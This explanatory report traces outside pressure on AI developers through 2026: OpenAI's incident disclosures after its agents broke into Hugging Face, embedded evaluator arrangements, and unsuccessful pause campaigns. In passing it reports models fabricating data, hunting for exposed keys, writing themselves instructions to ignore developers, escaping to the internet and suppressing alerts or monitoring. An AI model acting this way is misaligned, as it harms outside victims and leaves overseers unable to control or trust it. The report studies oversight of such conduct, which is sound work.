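On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a procedure for reporting future ones. In one, a model searched for access keys that other people had exposed online, failed to get the information it needed, and made up the earnings data it had been asked for. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers. The oldest case dated from the previous October.

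Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide what to do with it. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. An employee who thinks the teams have wrongly withheld an incident can appeal to senior leadership.

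The procedure's exception for complex cases weakens OpenAI's promise where outsiders need it most. If an agent broke into a hospital's network and the hospital didn't notice, this would be a complex case involving a third party, so neither the six-day nor the twelve-day limit would apply. OpenAI could issue an early notice but wouldn't have to. In July, it told the public one day after connecting its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. Some delay in public disclosure is reasonable, because publishing a flaw before the victim has fixed it invites other attackers. A fixed deadline for telling the victim privately would avoid that problem.

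OpenAI described the procedure as voluntary, and Chen said the industry had no shared disclosure standard. OpenAI's existing commitments also left a gap, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to models it had released and only "in some cases" to models in internal use. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason. Such a rule would also address OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, since it would apply to every developer.

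### The second pause and the November rules

Despite the August measures, a research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, written during the pause, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the proposal was not yet a rule.

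On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training and barred its frontier models from the internet while they trained, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It had also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the weaknesses they found, including new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. It is better for OpenAI to find such weaknesses itself than to hear about them from a victim, but these findings also suggest that the barriers will need constant testing.

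OpenAI collected its rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. They cover research, use by staff and public release, and require a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, models train offline, and the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

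A quick stop is an improvement on waiting for staff to decide. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, and OpenAI's problem in July was that nobody did. The agents spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's systems, and the alarm that led to their discovery came almost a week after they had left.

### What would have changed anyway

OpenAI would very likely have made most of the security repairs without outside pressure. Its agents had gained administrator access to the company's systems and could have damaged its research or exposed its secrets. It shut down the dangerous tests after its own alert on 19 July, starting before it knew of any link to Hugging Face. Astra's abilities gave OpenAI a separate reason to pause in August, and the September pause followed a new failure.

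The scale of the response is harder to explain by self-interest alone. In early July, OpenAI had repaired a serious internal breach and restarted its tests in two days. After the attack became public, it kept some work on hold for weeks. The greater harm must explain part of the difference, and the investigation's findings must explain another part. Hugging Face also contributed to those findings, because OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn how far the agents had gone if their victim had said nothing.

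Outsiders had the most influence on what OpenAI disclosed. It had kept the May and June events to itself until Hugging Face's announcement, and no specific AI law required it to publish a detailed technical report or invite METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine its models' behaviour. The September procedure came after Reuters' reporting and Bonta's investigation. OpenAI's staff may have wanted more openness for their own reasons, and some researchers who worked on the investigation plainly did. Even so, the company's silence before 16 July is strong evidence that it would have published much less, and later, without an outside victim.

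Bonta's lawsuit probably caused none of the November rules. OpenAI published them two days after he sued, but it had announced the most important one, offline training, more than three weeks earlier. His August investigation and September subpoena could have influenced the rules. Only internal drafts and messages would show how much.

### What outsiders still can't verify

The largest gap in OpenAI's disclosures is the missing list of incidents. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and the six cases it published in September would make up less than a tenth of them. Some of the others may be trivial, such as a model that opened a forbidden file and closed it again. Others may involve organisations that still don't know an agent entered their systems. Outsiders can't tell how serious the unpublished cases are without the list and a clear definition of what OpenAI counts as losing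 control.

OpenAI's reassurances also depend on its own records. It reported no impact on its customers' data and found no evidence of further damage in several places its agents had been. It may be right, but investigators find less when an intruder has had administrator access. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, so a lack of alerts is less reassuring.

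The outside reviewers examined only parts of the affair. METR and Redwood Research assessed how the models behaved, not which managers knew about the warnings or why they let the tests resume. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers, so much of its work may stay confidential.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. An outsider would need the original records and the monitoring system to check that claim. They would also want to know how often the system raises false alarms, because staff learn to ignore alarms when too many are false. Bonta can demand such records as his case proceeds, but OpenAI can ask the judge to keep them sealed because they would help future attackers.

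## Outside evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but belongs to an independent organisation. Without going to court, such an evaluator could read many of the records Bonta wants and publish a judgment on them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators roughly the access their own employees have. Anthropic has come fairly close to keeping that promise. OpenAI's November agreements offer much less access, and two of the four organisations that made them have said so.

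### Five days in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity by leaving. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him under their own names. The OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 while still at the company did so anonymously, but that letter criticised employers' conduct, which is riskier than calling a technology dangerous.

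By Friday, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. But the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong.

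Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published *We must pace the frontier*, an essay committing Anthropic to stronger outside assessment. The essay probably appeared on 11 or 12 September, since Solender's article from the morning of the 11th doesn't mention it. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too.

Altman's promise is easier to explain than Anthropic's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a response to Anthropic's promise. OpenAI would have looked bad if it had refused what its main rival had just offered, less than two months after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

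Coxon's part in Anthropic's promise is less certain. The order of events suggests that his warning and the alarm in Congress affected the timing, but Anthropic was already opening up to evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, and mentions a recent exercise in which embedded testers attacked a company's safeguards. Anthropic had also worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year. The outcry probably led Anthropic to make a public pledge of access that it was already expanding gradually.

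### From "employee-like" to "morally binding"

OpenAI set out its terms in more detail on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted assessors to "challenge our assumptions" and to check its safety cases, including whether staff had followed the conditions in them. It also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the right to request redactions. Those publication terms are reasonable for a security flaw that a criminal could exploit, but they already made the assessors' position quite different from an employee's.

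A week later OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties, so in practice a company that breaks its word risks only its reputation. A state might still sue a company that misled the public about its evaluators, as Bonta has done over OpenAI's assurances about its experiments, but it would have to rely on consumer protection law.

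The accord also gave OpenAI a promise that was easier to keep than Altman's pledge, because a company can partner with an evaluator without giving anyone an employee's access. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it said it was living up to the accord. Mowshowitz points out that it didn't mention the pledge.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, like METR, tests models for dangerous behaviour. Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

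| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Interpretability researchers | Unclear | People OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Two assessments, the second provisional | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitors | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
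| Systems open to them | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and monitoring systems | The inner workings of models | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and safety documents |
| Employees they may speak to | Those OpenAI has approved | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work | None listed for the first assessment | None listed, beyond a point of contact |
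| What they may publish | Two reports, with redactions | Findings as the work proceeds | Unclear | One report, with redactions and no results on internal models |
| Who settles disputes | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's contact, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

These terms are a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier contracts. According to excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors had to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it, and the contract's own terms were confidential. Now Transluce has editorial control over its report and has published its main conditions. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because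 a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Outside evaluators don't usually report directly to people with that power.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the worst of the restrictions. Transluce could tell the committee, but not the public, if it found that an internal model behaved like the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

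### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, about a month before OpenAI's. A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives most of the terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Staff | Six |
| Duration | Began by 15 October, end date unclear |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices |
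| Systems open to them | Company laptops and internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use |
| Employees they may speak to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| What they may publish | Their own assessments, with redactions in categories agreed beforehand |
| Who settles disputes | Anthropic can't veto a report, and METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified |

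The redaction categories include customer data, legal advice and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

Sizov reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR has less power and independence than those examiners. It can publish its opinion, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back. A bank can't choose its examiner or end the visit, and the examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change. Still, Anthropic's terms match the September promise much better than OpenAI's do.

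### Approved contacts and no Slack

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors at OpenAI had "very narrow scopes". She said only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

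If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee with a serious concern would therefore have to reveal it to OpenAI first. Few people are likely to do that so soon after the October dismissals, whatever the reasons for them.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the findings.

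The case for wider access is that testing a finished model misses some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company runs its monitors and responds to alarms, which evaluators can learn about from on-call staff but not from a copy of the model.

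OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce says OpenAI intends a broader assessment in early 2027, though the two have not settled the details.

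The lack of standards is a weak excuse. Altman did not need an industry standard to know what access his own employees had. Anthropic had already agreed to broader terms, and Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions.

Security is a better argument for going slowly. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. Every extra person with access to an unreleased model gives a thief another target. But OpenAI already requires Transluce's staff to work on its premises and devices, and restricting whom they may talk to adds little protection against theft.

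Two of the assessors agree with the critics about the access. Transluce wrote that its terms of access were "not comparable" to those of an employee. Apollo said its own terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo still went ahead, presumably because it thought it could learn something and might get better terms next time.

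Goodfire's work for OpenAI raises a different concern, about independence. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an audit. Transluce and METR should be able to survive without a developer's fees, since Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities, and METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

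### What METR found at Anthropic

The first substantial results came on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models do most of the work of building their successors may have little time to notice a problem. NPR reported that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies were to that point, and that some people in the field called for new regulation.

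Readers could see METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI would add to the risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material would have helped a rival. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

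The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had shared with METR a private version of its report and a large amount of other unpublished data. An outsider with only the public version could have suspected the same thing but would have had much less evidence.

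Anthropic had shown METR unpublished material before. METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted versions of an earlier Anthropic report and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered a February 2026 report, relied partly on five redacted passages and the answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic chose what to put in those documents, whereas an evaluator with a laptop and access to internal tools can look for evidence that nobody thought to offer.

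METR's findings have had no clear effect on Anthropic's decisions so far. EconoTimes reported that in early December the company postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027. The delay also fits the pacing Amodei called for in September, so it is weak evidence that METR influenced the decision.

### What the pilots' reports would have to show

Anthropic's arrangement does well on most of the tests for a substantive response. The terms are specific, and they give METR most of what the company had promised. Publishing an outsider's disagreement also has a real downside for the company. Nobody can yet say whether the arrangement will last, because Anthropic has not had to renew it after a finding that threatened a profitable product.

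OpenAI's agreements are also specific, and they bind the company more tightly than a blog post would. But they fulfill only part of Altman's promise, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the agreements, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore the findings when making decisions.

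The pilots' reports should therefore list what the assessors asked for and didn't get. Transluce has promised to do this. If OpenAI approves nearly every request, the narrow starting terms will matter less. If it refuses requests to see internal messages or speak to people who handled an incident, readers will know which conclusions to distrust.

The reports also need to state how much of OpenAI's activity the assessors could examine. Apollo will test, among other claims, that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. If models had tried this in one of every 50,000 tasks, and Apollo read the records of 10,000 tasks chosen at random, it would have about an 82% chance of finding no attempts. Finding none would be even weaker evidence if OpenAI had picked the records. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six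 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access is of limited use without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

Finally, a report should describe what the developer did about the findings. If Apollo discovers that a training method rewards deception, OpenAI could change the method, delay the model or explain why it disagrees, and evaluators could check on a second visit which of these it did. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January, and OpenAI will then have to decide how much access to allow in the fuller assessment it has said it plans.

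## Campaigns that did not get what they asked for

The evaluators at OpenAI got some access, though less than Altman had promised. Other campaigners got nothing they asked for, and looking only at the successes would make outside pressure seem more effective than it is. Most of the unsuccessful campaigners wanted developers to slow down or stop building more powerful AI. Some of them may have succeeded late, since Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay its next training run.

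### The six-month pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and said governments should impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

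More than 31,000 people signed, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and three DeepMind researchers. None of them could penalise a company for carrying on, so they could apply only reputational pressure.

Altman replied in April that an earlier draft of the letter had wrongly said OpenAI was training GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. He said the company wasn't training it and wouldn't be "for some time". He was describing a plan OpenAI already had, not partly complying with the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini. Musk had set up xAI the same month the letter appeared, and he announced the company in July.

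Altman also complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Yet Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) pointed out that in May he signed a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement was even less nuanced than the letter, but it contained no demands on him.

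The obvious objection to a pause was that rivals would catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building an AI that might be uncontrollable. That is a fair answer to a government worried about China, but it is less convincing to a company that could lose customers to a competitor in six months, which is why the letter called for everyone to stop together.

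When the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) said the letter had started a global conversation, and listed a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The letter may have contributed to all of these, but so did ChatGPT, which had alarmed many politicians on its own. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

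### Hunger strikes and a cheaper demand

On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He wanted the company to stop endangering lives by developing AI, to use its resources to negotiate an international halt, and to have Dario Amodei explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that he left a letter for Amodei with a security guard, asking for a meeting. By the second week he was telling Futurism that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation". Anthropic had not responded publicly after two weeks and does not appear to have done so since.

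Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter. Trazzi stopped within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he called on the company's managers and staff to do everything in their power to stop the race, but he asked DeepMind to halt only if the other developers did too.

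A hunger strike puts pressure on a company by making it look callous, but the company can often outlast the embarrassment. The company also has a defensible reason to refuse, since giving in to people who harm themselves would encourage others to do the same.

Trazzi's demand was much better designed than the method. A company that promises to stop if everyone else stops gives up almost nothing until its rivals agree, so refusing looks unreasonable. But the promise may never take effect, because nobody expects every developer in America and China to stop unless governments make them. Still, in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he joined a later protest because of the demand's "elegance" and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

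In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Trazzi's group, Stop The AI Race (2026), told supporters that it had asked Hassabis for this in September and concluded, "Public pressure works."

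There is little evidence for that. Hassabis said in the same answer that he was already on record about what he wanted, and that scientific collaboration near the arrival of AGI "was always my dream". The strike may have prompted Chang's question, but there is no public evidence that it did. Hassabis's opinion in an interview also doesn't commit Google to anything.

The group took the same demand to the other chief executives. Trazzi expected about 140 people at a march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March (*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, 2026). *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of people outside Anthropic. Protesters marched again in July. According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were involved. None of the chief executives appears to have made the promise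 the group asked for.

### Bans and blockades

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The institute lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as its 2023 letter received.

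The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and such broad support might eventually help persuade legislators. But a ban requires a law, and no country with a frontier developer has passed one, so the companies did not have to respond and continued developing AI.

Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of its members. OpenAI did not change its plans. A blockade can disrupt a morning's work, but the company can call the police and reopen the doors.

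PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt by lawful means, demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 but got no closer to a halt. Its British branch did better two months later with its narrower letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it could point to a promise Google had signed and because naming the testers was a small concession for Google.

### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 the Midas Project and another watchdog group, the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, an online collection of evidence about how OpenAI was run. It criticised the plan to remove the caps on investors' profits, conflicts of interest among OpenAI's leaders, rushed safety testing and Altman's record of candour. It argued that a company trying to build AGI should have leaders and oversight fit for that task.

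OpenAI met none of the main requests in full. Its October 2025 restructuring removed the profit caps but partly met the requests about the nonprofit's mission and independent directors. Altman is still chief executive, and OpenAI has announced no new inquiry into his conduct.

The two partial gains came from the attorneys general, who were negotiating with OpenAI before the Files appeared. The Files may have helped them, but most of the evidence in the Files was already public, so it embarrassed OpenAI less than the secret exit contracts that Kelsey Piper had published.

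### Weaker safety frameworks

Developers can also take back a promise they have already made, and critics have had no success in reversing the two best-known cases.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, said that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", meaning that the company would not release any model it still rated above medium risk after adding safeguards. The April 2025 version added an exception. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

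The company attached conditions. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Such an adjustment has some logic, because withholding a dangerous model does less good once people can get the same help elsewhere.

But the clause only requires OpenAI to stay more careful than its competitor, which is a low standard when the competitor is careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50. OpenAI could relax its own to stop 70 and still be more careful. The competitor could then cite that change to justify weakening its safeguards further. Critics raised this danger at once. OpenAI kept the clause, but does not appear to have used it.

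Anthropic made a larger change. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

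Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised regular public reports on risk, which outsiders can check. However, Anthropic already knew about competitors in 2023, when it made its commitment to pause. Such a commitment is most useful when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic dropped its commitment in those circumstances.

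Trazzi presented the march in March as coming after this change, so Anthropic faced protests as well as bad press. The company did not restore the old wording. Google deleted its weapons pledge in the same way, also because nobody outside the company had a right to insist on it.

### Senate Bill 1047

California legislators tried to create such a right in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths.

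OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

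Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53. It kept published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, but dropped the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. It also lowered the maximum penalty for a violation to $1 million. Under the vetoed bill, a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost a developer 10% of the computing cost of training the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

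### Why these campaigns failed

The table sets the failures beside two campaigns that worked.

| Campaign | Cost of agreeing | Who could penalise a refusal | Did it need rivals to agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | High | Nobody | Yes | No pause |
| Reichstadter's hunger strike | Very high | Nobody | No | No public answer |
| Conditional pause | Low until everyone agrees | Nobody | Only to take effect | Sympathy, no commitment |
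| Ban on superintelligence | Very high | Legislatures, which did not act | No, a law would bind them | No ban |
| The OpenAI Files | Mixed | Attorneys general, on some points | No | Partly met, through officials |
| Restoring the old frameworks | Possibly high | Nobody | Anthropic said so | No reversal |
| Senate Bill 1047 | Moderate | The state, had it become law | No, a law would bind them | Veto, then a weaker law |
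| OpenAI's exit contracts | Low | Its own staff | No | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Character.AI and minors | High | Courts and regulators | No | No open-ended chat for under-18s |

Cost only partly explains this. Character.AI stopped offering its main product to teenagers, which was expensive, while no chief executive promised the conditional pause, which would have cost almost nothing. Companies may have worried that even a conditional promise would lead to further demands, but that is a much smaller burden than closing a product to teenagers.

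Proof of a breach does not determine whether a campaign succeeds either. Anthropic and OpenAI published the new text of their frameworks, so no leak was needed to show that they had weakened them. Evidence helped Piper because OpenAI's employees read it and had their own money at stake. It did much less for the Midas Project, most of whose readers had no leverage over the company.

The fear that rivals won't follow is at least partly sincere, since a developer that stops alone may lose customers to someone less careful. But that fear can't explain why three of the biggest developers opposed Senate Bill 1047, because the bill would have applied to every large developer doing business in California. They had other objections, including a preference for federal rules.

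A lack of leverage is the explanation that best fits the cases. Someone could impose serious consequences on the developer for refusing in both successes, but in only a minority of the failures. Leverage isn't sufficient, as Musk found when he sued OpenAI too late, and nine cases chosen for comparison can't establish a general rule. But they suggest that campaigns would do better to look for someone with power over a developer than to collect more signatures.

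### Do such campaigns work slowly?

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, considers the 2023 letter a success even though nobody paused. He says it made the dangers of AI a mainstream concern, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*. If he is right, the letter's effect might show up years later. Several developers did begin to talk about slowing down in 2026.

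In July, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, so that society could have more time if it needed it. The statement now has 1,171 signatories, including Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the appeal to OpenAI's security incident.

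Amodei's September essay followed, and Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to work such as alignment.

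Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models, restricted its own use of another, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

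The delay was a substantive step, since idle plans and reassigned engineers cost money, and METR's staff inside the company should be able to see whether the run has started. It was still far less than campaigners had wanted, because six weeks is under a quarter of the pause requested in the 2023 letter, only one company was delaying, and its smaller research projects continued. Nothing obliges Anthropic to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

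Amodei's explanation for his change of mind gives campaigners little credit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributes the change to AI's sharp acceleration of AI research since about the summer and to the Hugging Face attack, which showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He mentions the 2023 letter only to say that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He had been harsher in January 2026, when he complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

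The order of events supports Amodei's account, although an executive has reasons not to admit that protesters moved him. In February 2026, after almost three years of campaigning, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, which would be odd if public pressure had been building steadily inside the company. It changed direction only after its models improved faster and a competitor lost control of its agents. Even then, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

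Commercial motives are possible too. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would help the leader stay ahead. That could explain a call for industry-wide limits, but delaying alone gives rivals time to catch up. The delay can't have helped to sell the shares either, if investors learned of it only on 30 November, because Anthropic had completed its $81 billion offering and begun trading on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

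The best evidence for outside influence involves the companies' employees. Amodei's September essay took its slogan from their statement and linked to it. Stephanie Chan, who signed the statement, wrote beneath it that prominent AI leaders, including Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. If she meant his answer at Davos, and if the hunger strike in London had led Chang to ask him the question, then the strike contributed to the essay. Each step is plausible, but only the connection between the employees' statement and the essay is documented.

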